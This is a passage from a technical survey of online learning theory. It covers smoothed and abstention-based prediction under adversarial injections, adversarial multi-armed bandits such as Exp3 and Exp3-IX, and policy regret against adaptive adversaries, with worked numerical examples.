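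The last row, the most recent result, comes from *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm uses one search per round and doesn't need to know σ or T. In each round it adds fresh random noise to every past example and follows the rule that best fits the noisy examples. The noise makes the choice of rule less sensitive to any single answer. The bound is √d times the optimum, and in the bottom right corner it equals the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing there.

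When σ = 1, the items are independent draws from an unknown distribution and only the answers are adversarial. For this case, *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) removes the extra factor with a very similar algorithm. Its regret is of order √(dT) up to logarithms, compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier method based on searches. With d = 1 and 100,000 rounds, these rates are about 316 and 5,600.

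Numerical predictions behave differently near σ = 1. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) studies the squared error of linear predictors when the base measure is unknown. In d ≥ 2 dimensions, the best regret over T rounds grows like √((1/σ − 1)dT) for any σ below 1, but only logarithmically in T when σ is exactly 1. The square-root term still shrinks gradually as σ approaches 1. With d = 2 and T = 100,000, it falls from about 450 at σ = 0.5 to about 45 at σ = 0.99.

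### Injected items and the option to abstain

A smoothed adversary must use some randomness in every round, but a bot that quotes prices to a shop's algorithm may use none. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model for this case. The adversary first fixes a distribution for the clean items and a correct rule from the class. In each round, it either has a clean item drawn at random from that distribution or injects any item it chooses. The learner sees the item but doesn't know whether it was injected. It predicts yes or no, or abstains, and then sees the correct answer.

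Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only if the item was clean. The adversary may inject any number of items. Goel and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a program should leave a strange case to a doctor instead of guessing.

For the price rules, a learner does well by predicting only when all the remaining limits agree. It never makes a mistake, and it abstains on a clean price only if that price lies between the highest accepted price and the lowest refused one. The earlier argument for independent random prices applies to both ends of this range, so on average the learner abstains on at most about 29 clean prices in a million rounds. Injected prices cannot increase this number, because a truthful answer can only narrow the range.

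A cautious learner fails on slightly richer classes. Suppose each customer accepts only prices within a band so narrow that clean prices almost never fall in it. A new price might still lie in the band no matter how many refusals the learner has seen, so the learner has to risk some mistakes or abstain in nearly every round.

The list of stand-ins from the smoothed model does not help either, because the adversary can inject items on which the correct rule and its stand-in disagree, until no rule on the list fits the answers.

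### The weighted shattering potential

Goel and colleagues' algorithm decides when to risk an answer by measuring how uncertain future clean items are under the remaining rules. V is the set of rules the learner still considers possible, and ρₖ(V) is the probability that the rules in V can produce every pattern of answers on k fresh clean items. For k = 1, this is the probability that the answer to a clean item is still uncertain. The algorithm works through the values of k one at a time, starting from d. It makes at most d² log T mistakes and, in expectation, abstains on at most 6d clean items.

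Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all the levels into one number, the weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = Σₖ βᵏ ρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d.

The learner chooses β > 0, and ρ₀ is 1 as long as any rule remains. For each new item, the learner computes what the potential would be after a yes and after a no. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer with the larger value. After a mistake, it discards the rules that gave the wrong answer.

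The bound on mistakes follows from how far the potential can fall. It starts at no more than 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d, and it never drops below 1 because the correct rule always remains. Each mistake leaves the learner with the smaller of the two values, so it multiplies the potential by at most 3/4. After M mistakes,

1 ≤ (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d, and therefore M ≤ d log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

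For the abstentions, take a new item x and a sample of k clean items. If the rules that say yes to x can produce every pattern on the sample, and the rules that say no to x can too, then V can produce every pattern on the sample and x together. Writing V₁ and V₀ for the two groups of rules, this gives

ρₖ(V₁) + ρₖ(V₀) ≤ ρₖ(V) + eₖ(x),

where eₖ(x) is the probability that V can produce every pattern on x and k fresh clean items. If x is itself a clean draw, the average of eₖ(x) is simply ρₖ₊₁(V). Multiplying by βᵏ and adding up the levels, the extra terms average at most Θ(V)/β, since βᵏρₖ₊₁ is 1/β times the next term of the potential.

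When the learner abstains, the two possible potentials add up to more than 1.5 Θ(V), so the extra terms exceed 0.5 Θ(V). By Markov's inequality, this happens on a clean item with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of abstentions on clean items over T rounds is therefore at most 2T/β.

With d = 1 and β = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and on average at most 2 clean abstentions. With d = 10, these limits are 480 and 2, while the earlier bounds of Goel and colleagues give about 1,380 and 60.

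In the price example, if clean prices are uniform between 0 and 1 and the possible limits span a range of width w, the potential is 1 + 1,000,000w, so the learner never abstains while w is at least one millionth. An adversary that injects midpoints can halve the range with each mistake, and after 20 mistakes the range is just under one millionth wide. From then on, the learner abstains whenever the adversary injects the midpoint, and clean prices fall inside the range less than once per million rounds on average.

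### When the learner does not know the clean distribution

Calculating this potential requires knowing the distribution of the clean items. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a learner without this knowledge must sometimes lose order √T, even if the VC dimension is 1. Their construction uses a large tree in which each rule labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf "yes" and all other nodes "no".

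For a million rounds, the adversary might use 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block draws its items from the 1,000 branches at the next fork on the correct path, only one of which should be labeled yes. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects the rest. All the blocks look alike to the learner, so each time it abstains, there is a 1/1,000 chance that the item is clean. If it predicts no before the correct branch has appeared, it is wrong with a probability of the same order. Its total loss is therefore of order 1,000 whatever it does.

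To prove upper bounds, Edelman and Goel use robust witnesses, which are small sets of earlier examples that determine the answer to another item, even after the adversary adds more truthful examples. Their learner predicts only when a mistake would reduce a total score over such small sets by a fixed amount. If items are points in a plane and each rule divides the plane with a straight line, the combined number of mistakes and clean abstentions over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000.

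*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension d, against an oblivious adversary. Its algorithm forms many candidate collections of past items, at least one of which happens to be entirely clean, and combines learners based on each. For any α up to 1/3, it makes at most order T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) abstentions on clean items, up to logarithmic factors.

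Blanchard and colleagues improved this to order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions for any 0 ≤ α < 1. With d = 1 and a million rounds, a learner allowed about 1,000 mistakes would have about 1,000 clean abstentions, compared with 100,000 under the earlier bound. They also proved that for some classes, no learner can improve this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. Choosing α to balance the two errors gives a total of order √(dT).

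Their learner replaces the probabilities with a count of sets of past items. A set is, in effect, open if the answers to all the other items leave every combination of answers to its own items possible. In the price example, only the highest accepted price and the lowest refused price are open. An open set of k items has weight βᵏ, and the potential is the total weight of the open sets. Using the fraction of sets that are open would be unsafe, because the adversary could lower it by injecting the same item many times.

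Each new item multiplies this total by at most 1 + β, while each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. The total never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes when β is small. If each past item in turn were presented last, the learner would abstain on at most about 2d/β of them. Since the clean items arrive in random order, the learner abstains on the i-th clean item with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

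With d = 1, T = 1,000,000 and β = 0.001, these bounds give about 3,500 mistakes and 14,500 clean abstentions. Giving older items more weight removes the logarithmic factor from the abstentions and gives the tradeoff above. A variant for learners that see no answer after abstaining achieves nearly the same rates.

### Injections that react

If the learner knows the clean distribution, the bounds of 48 mistakes and 2 abstentions also hold against adaptive adversaries, because the proof goes round by round and each clean item is a fresh draw regardless of what happened before. The counting argument for unknown distributions may not carry over to adaptive adversaries. It relies on reordering the clean items, and an adaptive adversary might have injected different items if the order had been different.

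For adaptive injections, Blanchard and colleagues therefore require a finite reduction dimension D, which limits how many different sets of rules can remain after the learner has seen a few answers. The number of sets that can be told apart on any n items must be at most n^D. Their learner then makes order T^α + d²D log⁴T mistakes and abstains on order d²D T^(1−α) log⁴T clean items.

This covers linear classifiers in any number of dimensions p, with factors of p⁵ log⁵T in the bound. The growth rate in T is nearly optimal, but log⁵T is about 500,000 for a million rounds, so the bound becomes informative only for much longer sequences. Yu and Blanchard asked whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against adaptive injections. The new theorem answers this only for classes with a suitable reduction dimension.

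### What the guarantees depend on

The potential never falls below 1 because truthful answers keep the correct rule among the possible ones. If a customer would pay up to 0.6 and the adversary could report a refusal at 0.1, a learner that trusted the report would discard the correct limit, and after the next purchase above 0.1, no limit would fit both answers. Smoothed adversaries may choose the answers freely, but in that setting the learner is compared only with the best rule in hindsight, which may itself often be wrong.

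Letting the learner abstain on injected items without penalty matters just as much. In the price example, the adversary can inject the midpoint of the remaining range in all 999,980 rounds after the twentieth mistake. The learner abstains each time and incurs no loss. If each abstention counted as even a tenth of a mistake, the learner's loss would be about 100,000.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that their proof for an unknown distribution and an oblivious adversary uses only the random order of the clean items, which is less than the model assumes. The adversary could choose every clean price, as long as the prices were shuffled at random before they arrived. If it could also choose the order, it could present the midpoint sequence as clean, and every abstention would count against the learner.

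## How can a learner do well when an adversary sets every reward?

When an adversary sets every reward, the data may contain no randomness. In a bandit problem with finitely many arms, the learner can make up for this by randomizing its choices, and the best regret guarantees grow like √T, as they do for random rewards.

The algebra is simpler with losses, so let an arm's loss be 1 minus its reward. In the shop example, the loss is 1 if the visitor doesn't click and 0 if they do. Regret is then the learner's total loss minus the smallest total loss of any arm, which is the same number as before.

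### Why the learner must choose at random

Suppose an adversary can predict which arm a deterministic learner will choose next, and gives that arm a loss of 1 and every other arm a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses T. Since only one arm has a loss in each round, the K arms' total losses add up to T, so the best arm loses at most T/K. The learner's regret is at least T(1 − 1/K), which is 90,000 clicks for ten products and 100,000 visitors. UCB and arm elimination are both deterministic, so both can suffer this regret.

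A learner that draws each product with probability 1/10 avoids this trap, because the adversary can no longer tell which product to punish. But it never learns, so even if one product gets every click, it still shows that product to only a tenth of the visitors. A good learner has to shift its probabilities towards the better arms while keeping each draw unpredictable.

### Exponential weights and estimated losses

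If the learner could see every arm's loss after each round, it could give each arm the weight exp(−η × total loss so far) and draw arms in proportion to their weights. The learning rate η sets how quickly the learner reacts to losses. With η = 0.002, an arm whose total loss is 500 higher than another's is about 2.7 times less likely to be drawn.

A bandit learner sees only the loss of the arm it played, so it has to estimate the rest. Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced in 1995, does this as follows, where L̂(a) is the estimated total loss of arm a and starts at zero:

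1. Give each arm a probability pₜ(a) proportional to exp(−ηL̂(a)).
2. Draw an arm aₜ and observe its loss ℓₜ(aₜ).
3. Add ℓₜ(aₜ)/pₜ(aₜ) to the estimated total of the drawn arm, and nothing to the others.

Dividing by the probability is known as importance weighting. If the learner shows the lamp with probability 0.2 and the lamp's loss is 1, the estimate is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. In general, the estimate ℓ̂ₜ(a) has the average

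pₜ(a) × ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) + (1 − pₜ(a)) × 0 = ℓₜ(a).

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every arm, including those the learner didn't play, but its variance is ℓₜ(a)²(1/pₜ(a) − 1). For a loss of 1, the variance is 4 if the learner plays the arm with probability 0.2, and 999 if the probability is 0.001.

With ten products, η = 0.00215 and equal starting probabilities, a failed display adds 10 to a product's estimated loss and lowers its probability from 10% to about 9.8%. If a product's probability is only 0.1%, a failed display adds 1,000 to its estimated loss and removes 88% of its weight.

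### The proof

Let Wₜ be the sum of all the weights after round t, so that W₀ = K. Since e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0,

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−ηℓ̂ₜ(a)) ≤ 1 − η Σₐ pₜ(a)ℓ̂ₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ pₜ(a)ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

Only the drawn arm has a nonzero estimate. In the first sum its probability cancels, which leaves the loss the learner really suffered, ℓₜ(aₜ). In the second sum only one of two factors cancels, which leaves at most 1/pₜ(aₜ). This is where the variance enters. Taking logarithms, using ln(1 + x) ≤ x and adding up the rounds gives

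ln W_T ≤ ln K − η Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) + (η²/2) Σₜ 1/pₜ(aₜ).

But W_T is at least the weight of any single arm a, so ln W_T ≥ −ηL̂_T(a). Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η,

Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − L̂_T(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ 1/pₜ(aₜ).

Now average over the learner's draws. L̂_T(a) averages to the arm's true total loss. The average of 1/pₜ(aₜ) is Σₐ pₜ(a) × 1/pₜ(a) = K, however small some of the probabilities are, because the learner seldom draws an arm with a small probability. The expected regret against any given arm is therefore at most

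(ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The first term comes from learning slowly and the second from noisy estimates. They are equal when η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), which gives a bound of √(2KT ln K). For K = 10 and T = 100,000, η is 0.00215, each term is 1,073, and the bound is 2,146 clicks. This proof largely follows Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, who also show that a learner that doesn't know T can lower η over time and achieve a bound of 2√(KT ln K), or about 3,035 clicks.

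With full feedback, the second term would be ηT/2 and the bound would be √(2T ln K), or 679. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out, seeing one loss instead of all K multiplies the bound by √K.

### How close this is to the best possible

The lower bound of order √(KT) for random rewards also applies here, because an adversary can choose its rewards at random. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the bound as √(KT)/20. Exp3's upper bound is larger only by a factor of order √(ln K), so an adversary that sets every reward can increase the worst-case regret by at most that factor compared with random rewards.

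Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed even this factor in 2009 with an algorithm called INF. One version of it gives each arm the probability 1/(η(L̂(a) − c))², with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An arm that falls behind loses probability much more slowly than under Exp3, so its estimates are less noisy. A general bound in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) implies that this version has pseudo-regret of at most 2√(2KT). With ten products, that is 2,828, which is more than Exp3's bound. The INF bound is smaller than Exp3's only when there are 55 or more arms.

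Worst-case bounds can also be too pessimistic to be useful. If only 3% of visitors click on the best product, it earns 3,000 clicks, and a regret bound of 2,146 allows the learner to miss most of them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report bounds of order √(KG), up to logarithms, where G is the best arm's total reward. In this example, √(KG) is about 173 clicks.

Other kinds of easy data don't help a bandit learner in the worst case. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) constructs loss sequences in which the same arm is best in every round and the arms' losses in any round differ by at most order √(K/T). Every bandit algorithm can still have regret of order √(KT) on such data, whereas a learner with full feedback can exploit both properties.

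### Unlucky draws

Exp3's bound holds on average over the learner's random draws, and single runs can be much worse. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and two products. The kettle has a loss of 0 in each round of the first half and 1 in each round of the second, while the lamp has a loss of 0.28 in the first half and 0 in the second. Exp3 soon shows the lamp very rarely. If it happens to draw the lamp when its probability is down to 1 in 20,000, it adds 5,600 to the lamp's estimated loss. The kettle would then have to fail about 6,800 times before Exp3 showed the lamp often again, but the second half has only 5,000 rounds. The learner therefore keeps showing the kettle and ends with a total loss of about 5,000, compared with 1,400 for always showing the lamp.

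The regret in such a run is about 3,600, although the bound on the average is 167. In most other runs the learner switches to the lamp in time and does slightly better than either product alone, which pulls the average down. Pogodin and Lattimore proved that, for Exp3 and a large class of related algorithms, plain importance weighting typically gives the regret a variance of order T², the largest order possible when losses lie between 0 and 1.

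### Adversaries that react

The proof bounds the expected value of the regret against each arm separately, and the largest of these values is the pseudo-regret. The argument goes round by round and allows each loss to depend on earlier draws, so the bound of 2,146 also holds against adaptive adversaries. If the adversary is oblivious, the best arm is fixed from the start, so the same bound applies to the expected regret. This last step does not extend to adaptive adversaries, which can make the best arm depend on the learner's random draws.

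In *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Dani and Hayes (2006) describe an attack of this kind. With a kettle, a lamp and 100,000 rounds, Exp3 has η = 0.0026 and a pseudo-regret bound of 527. The adversary uses past rounds to work out the current probability that Exp3 picks the kettle, and tries to keep it near 0.1%. When the probability is 0.1% or higher, the adversary gives the kettle a loss of 1 and the lamp a loss of 0. When it is lower, the adversary swaps the losses.

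While the kettle's probability is above the target, the learner shows the lamp almost every time, loses nothing and doesn't change its weights. It takes about 1,000 rounds on average to draw the kettle, with a standard deviation also of about 1,000. The kettle then fails, and that one failure pushes its probability far below the target. After that, the lamp fails about 1,000 rounds in a row while the kettle's probability climbs back in small, almost perfectly regular steps.

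Over about 50 such cycles, the random waiting times give the learner's regret against the kettle a standard deviation of about 7,000. This regret is negative on average, so the pseudo-regret stays small. But when the waits are short, the kettle earns far more than the learner, and regret is measured against whichever arm did best. By a rough calculation, the expected regret is nearly 2,000, almost four times the bound on the pseudo-regret. Dani and Hayes proved that some adversary of this type forces an expected regret of order T^(2/3) on Exp3, whatever Exp3's settings. This corrected an earlier claim that Exp3's √T bound covered this case.

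With full feedback, an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices doesn't increase the best achievable expected regret, but the learner may need more memory. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) shows that sublinear regret over n options requires a memory of about √n against such an adaptive adversary, or about 1,000 for a million options. If the adversary is oblivious, meaning it fixes all the rewards in advance, a power of log(nT) is enough over T rounds.

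### Keeping the estimates under control

Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, controls the variance by drawing an arm uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds and by adding a bonus to every arm's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for arms that it is less likely to draw. With ten products and 100,000 visitors, it draws uniformly in about 1.6% of rounds, even after it has learned which products are bad.

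In *Explore no more*, Neu (2015) found that a much smaller change is enough. His algorithm, Exp3-IX (IX stands for "implicit exploration"), estimates the loss of the drawn arm as ℓ/(p + γ) instead of ℓ/p, with γ = η/2. In the ten-product example, γ is about 0.0011. When an arm drawn with probability 10% fails, the failure counts as 9.9 instead of 10. At a probability of 0.1%, it counts as about 480 instead of 1,000. No estimate can exceed 1/γ, about 930. Because the algorithm underestimates the losses of rarely drawn arms, it tries those arms a little more often.

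The proof shows that an arm's estimated total rarely exceeds its true total by much. For losses between 0 and 1, a short calculation gives

ℓ/(p + γ) ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ/p)/(2γ).

The average of exp(2γℓ̂) is therefore at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ). So the product of the factors exp(2γ(ℓ̂ − ℓ)) over all rounds has an expected value of at most 1, even if the adversary chooses each loss based on earlier draws. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Taking logarithms and applying a union bound over the K arms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ), which is about 3,200 for δ = 1%. The downward bias makes the learner's own loss look smaller than it is, which adds at most about γKT, or 1,073, to the bound.

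The table gives the guarantees for ten products and 100,000 visitors, with δ = 1% known in advance where it appears.

| Algorithm | What the bound covers | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | pseudo-regret | √(2KT ln K) | 2,146 |
| INF | pseudo-regret | 2√(2KT) | 2,828 |
| Exp3.P | regret in 99% of runs | 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) | 13,500 |
| Exp3-IX | regret in 99% of runs | 2√(2KT ln(K/δ)) | 7,400 |

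Neu also gives a setting of Exp3-IX that works for every δ at once. Averaging its bound over δ shows that the expected regret is at most about 5,900, even against an adaptive adversary.

These rates leave little room for improvement. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved that no algorithm keeps its regret below order √(KT ln(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. They also showed that an algorithm with expected regret of order √(KT) must have a worse tail, with ln(1/δ) outside the square root. Audibert and Bubeck conjectured in 2010 that no algorithm achieves expected regret of order √(KT) against every adaptive adversary. Exp3-IX is still used against adaptive adversaries, for example in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025).

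### What the proof relies on

Exp3's guarantee requires that losses are bounded, that the adversary cannot foresee the learner's fresh random draws, that the learner sees the true loss of the arm it chose, and that the learner is compared with a single fixed arm.

If losses can be as large as M, the learner can divide them by M and run Exp3, but the regret bound is then M times larger. With no limit on M, no bound is possible. The adversary can wait for the last round and put a loss of M on the arm the learner is most likely to choose. The learner chooses that arm with probability at least 1/K, so its expected loss grows by at least M/K. *Regret Bounds and Reinforcement Learning Exploration of EXP-based Algorithms* (2020) studies unbounded rewards and obtains the optimal rate only when T is large enough. Unbounded rewards are easier to handle when they are random, because their largest values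 aren't timed to hurt the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe versions of UCB that need only a finite variance.

The adversary may know Exp3's program and its current probabilities, but not the next draw. If it learns the draw in advance, the regret is again T(1 − 1/K). Reusing old draws is almost as bad. If the learner draws one product for each block of 1,000 visitors, an adaptive adversary can see the choice after the first visitor and give that product a loss of 1 for the other 999. Over 100 blocks, the learner loses at least 99,900, while the best product loses about 10,000 at most.

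An adversary can bias the estimate by choosing a false report after the draw. If an arm has a 0.1% chance of being drawn, one false loss of 1 adds 1,000 to its estimated total loss. Di and Gu explain that an adversary who must decide before the draw cannot gain from this on average, because the large weight applies only about once in 1,000 rounds.

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm because no learner can keep up with the best arm of each round. If the adversary picks a product at random each round and gives it a loss of 0 and the others a loss of 1, every learner loses 90,000 on average, while someone who always picked the right product would lose nothing. A learner can still compete with sequences that switch arms a limited number of times. Against the best sequence with at most S switches, a version of Exp3.P has regret of order √(KTS ln(KT/S)), which is about 10,700 for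 ten switches, leaving out constants. Standard regret also calculates the fixed arm's total from the losses that occurred, whereas policy regret uses the losses the adversary would have set if the learner had always played that arm. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proved in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

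## Is low regret still worth having when the adversary reacts to the learner?

Exp3 keeps its ordinary regret low even against an adversary that reacts, but a learner with low ordinary regret can still miss almost all the reward it could have had. Suppose a rival lures away the shop's next visitor every time the shop shows the kettle, but does nothing when it shows the lamp. Any visitor who stays will click on either product. If the shop shows the kettle to 100,000 visitors, it gets one click, whereas always showing the lamp would have got 100,000. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because the lamp would also have failed with each of the 99,999 visitors the rival lured away.

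An algorithm can therefore lower its regret by earning more reward. Arora and colleagues point out that it can also do so by provoking reactions that make every alternative look as bad as its own choices.

### The two formulas

Write ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. In expectation over the learner's draws,

ordinary regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ)] − minₐ E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)]

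policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

The formulas differ only in the last term. In ordinary regret, that term keeps the learner's actual past choices, as if someone could play arm a while the adversary kept reacting to those choices, even though nobody could play that way. If the adversary is oblivious, past choices don't affect the losses, so the formulas give the same number.

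### Why no learner can guarantee low policy regret

The proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the first action. Whatever program the learner runs, there is some arm y that it chooses first with probability p of at least 1/K. The adversary sets every loss to 0 in round 1. In all later rounds, it sets every loss to 1 if the learner chose y first, and to 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing any other arm would have given zero loss. Learning can't reduce this loss, since no later action can undo the first one. With ten products and 100,000 visitors, the policy regret is at least about 10,000, and for a deterministic learner it is 99,999. The ordinary regret is zero, because all arms have the same loss in each round.

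Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that targets Exp3. It runs a copy of the algorithm on the learner's past actions and sets each arm's loss to the probability that Exp3 will draw that arm next. Exp3's expected loss in each round is then Σₐ pₜ(a)², which is at least 1/K. For the ten products, the total expected loss is at least 10,000.

A shop that always showed the kettle would do far better against the same adversary. Exp3 divides each observed loss by the arm's probability. Here the kettle's loss equals its probability, so every display adds 1 to its estimated loss. The copy's probability of drawing the kettle therefore falls exponentially, and so does the kettle's loss. With η = 0.00215, the shop's losses add up to about 49. Exp3's policy regret is therefore more than 9,900, although its ordinary pseudo-regret still obeys the usual bound of 2,146.

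### Adversaries with a limited memory

Learning becomes possible if the adversary reacts only to the learner's recent actions. An adversary has memory m if each loss depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0, and the rival who reacts to the last display has memory 1.

Arora and colleagues convert any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret against such adversaries. The method, called mini-batching, divides the rounds into batches of length τ, with τ greater than m:

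1. At the start of a batch, the base algorithm draws one arm.
2. The learner plays that arm for all τ rounds.
3. The base algorithm receives the average loss of the batch and updates once.

Let R(J) be the base algorithm's regret bound for J rounds against an adaptive adversary. Summed over the T/τ batches, its average losses exceed those of a fixed arm a by at most R(T/τ). Each average is over τ rounds, so the difference in total loss is at most τR(T/τ).

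This comparison still uses the learner's real past at the start of each batch. But after m rounds of playing a, the adversary remembers nothing else, and the remaining losses are exactly those of a learner that had always played a. The first m rounds of a batch can differ by at most 1 each, which adds at most Tm/τ in total. An incomplete batch at the end adds at most τ. Together,

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

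Longer batches make the adversary's memory matter less but give the base algorithm fewer updates. For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use R(J) = √(7JK ln K). With two arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, their formula gives batches of 47 rounds. The bound's three terms are then about 21,360, 21,280 and 47, which add up to about 42,700, or 4.3% of the number of rounds. Using the sharper Exp3 bound √(2JK ln K), with batches of 113 rounds, reduces the total to about 26,700.

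The bound grows like T^(2/3), so over a billion rounds the original version guarantees a loss of at most about 0.4% per round. More generally, an ordinary regret of order T^q becomes a policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

Knowing m helps the learner, though it isn't necessary. A learner that knows m can leave the first m losses of each batch out of the average, and the base algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries. With the best batch length, the bound grows like m^(1/3) instead of m + 1.

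### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

The simplest adversary with memory 1 fixes its losses in advance and adds 1 to the learner's loss each time the learner changes arms, a switching cost that a fixed arm never incurs. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that, for every bandit learner, some loss sequence forces a regret of at least K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T), including switching costs. For two arms and a million rounds this is only about 6, so the result matters for its growth rate. With full feedback, learners can keep regret, including switching costs, to order √(T log K), because they can compare arms without switching.

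In the lower bound, noise shared by the arms hides a small difference between them. An earlier version, in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), gives both arms the same random walk, except that one arm's losses are always lower or always higher by ε. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the steps of the walk. When it switches, the change in loss also includes an added or subtracted ε, which the walk's random step partly hides.

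If the steps have a standard deviation of about 1, detecting the difference takes order 1/ε² switches. A learner that never detects it loses order εT. These two losses are of the same order when ε = T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and both losses are of order 10,000.

An ordinary random walk typically drifts 1,000 step lengths in a million steps, so the losses don't stay between 0 and 1. Dekel and colleagues instead let each round build on an earlier one, whose number is found by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0. Round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then the starting value, so its noise is the sum of four random steps. In a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps. Each switch also separates at most 20 rounds from the rounds they build on, which limits how much the learner can find out from the switch.

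Any algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T, such as Exp3, can therefore switch arms order T times, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound also covers problems in which actions lead to new states, because the previous arm can serve as the state.

For years, the best upper and lower bounds for switching costs differed by a factor of log T. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, closed this gap and found the exact rate, up to a constant:

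K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/K).

Playing a single arm throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches at random times within a batch and compares the average losses over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds before and after each switch. The observations closest to the switch are included in every comparison, so they count most. The learner also sometimes leaves its current arm briefly after a high loss, which offsets the extra variance from playing the same arm for many rounds.

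The improvement is theoretical for now because the proven constant is 310. For two arms and a million rounds, that gives a regret bound of about 700,000, which is much worse than the bound for mini-batching. Gan's result also assumes that losses are fixed in advance, apart from the switching cost, so it doesn't cover every adversary with a limited memory.

### When the two regrets conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that policy regret and ordinary regret can be incompatible, so that every learner with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other. Policy regret is therefore not simply a stricter version of ordinary regret.

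Their example works like customer loyalty. In each round, a shop charges a regular price or a high price. Customers come only if the shop charged the regular price in each of the previous two rounds. When they come, the shop earns 0.5 at the regular price or 1 at the high price.

| Strategy over 100,000 rounds | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always regular | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
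| Regular, regular, high, repeated | 33,300 | 0 | 16,700 |

A shop that always charges the regular price has large ordinary regret because the high price would have earned twice as much in any single round. But after each round at the high price, the shop has no customers for two rounds. A shop can therefore earn close to 50,000 only by charging the regular price almost all the time, which makes its ordinary regret close to 50,000 too. Policy regret is the better guide in this example.

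Against other adversaries, policy regret is the misleading measure. Suppose the product shown in the previous round always has a loss of 1 and the other nine have a loss of 0. Alternating between two products would never fail, but any fixed product fails in 99,999 of 100,000 rounds. A learner that plays in batches of 1,000 can therefore fail 99,900 times without any policy regret. Exp3 without batches fails at most about 12,100 times on average, because some product has an expected total loss of at most 10,000 on the losses that Exp3's own choices produce.

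A stronger benchmark, complete policy regret, compares the learner with the best sequence of actions, including sequences that alternate between actions. It is often too demanding. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) notes that in some problems no learner can minimize it efficiently, even when the adversary's memory is limited.

The conflict disappears in repeated games if both players use algorithms like Exp3. Such algorithms change their probabilities by only order 1/√T per round. If one player had chosen its last m actions differently, the other's current probabilities would differ by order m/√T. Over T rounds, this changes the total reward by order m√T, so low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. For a million rounds and m = 10, the change in total reward is of order 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

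That theorem uses a limited form of policy regret, which replaces only the last m actions in each round's history. An opponent that learns slowly might behave very differently if the learner had played differently for thousands of rounds, and the theorem doesn't account for this. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) avoids the problem, in games whose state also changes, by assuming that the opponent's strategy depends only on the learner's last m strategies.

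### How an opponent can profit from a known learner

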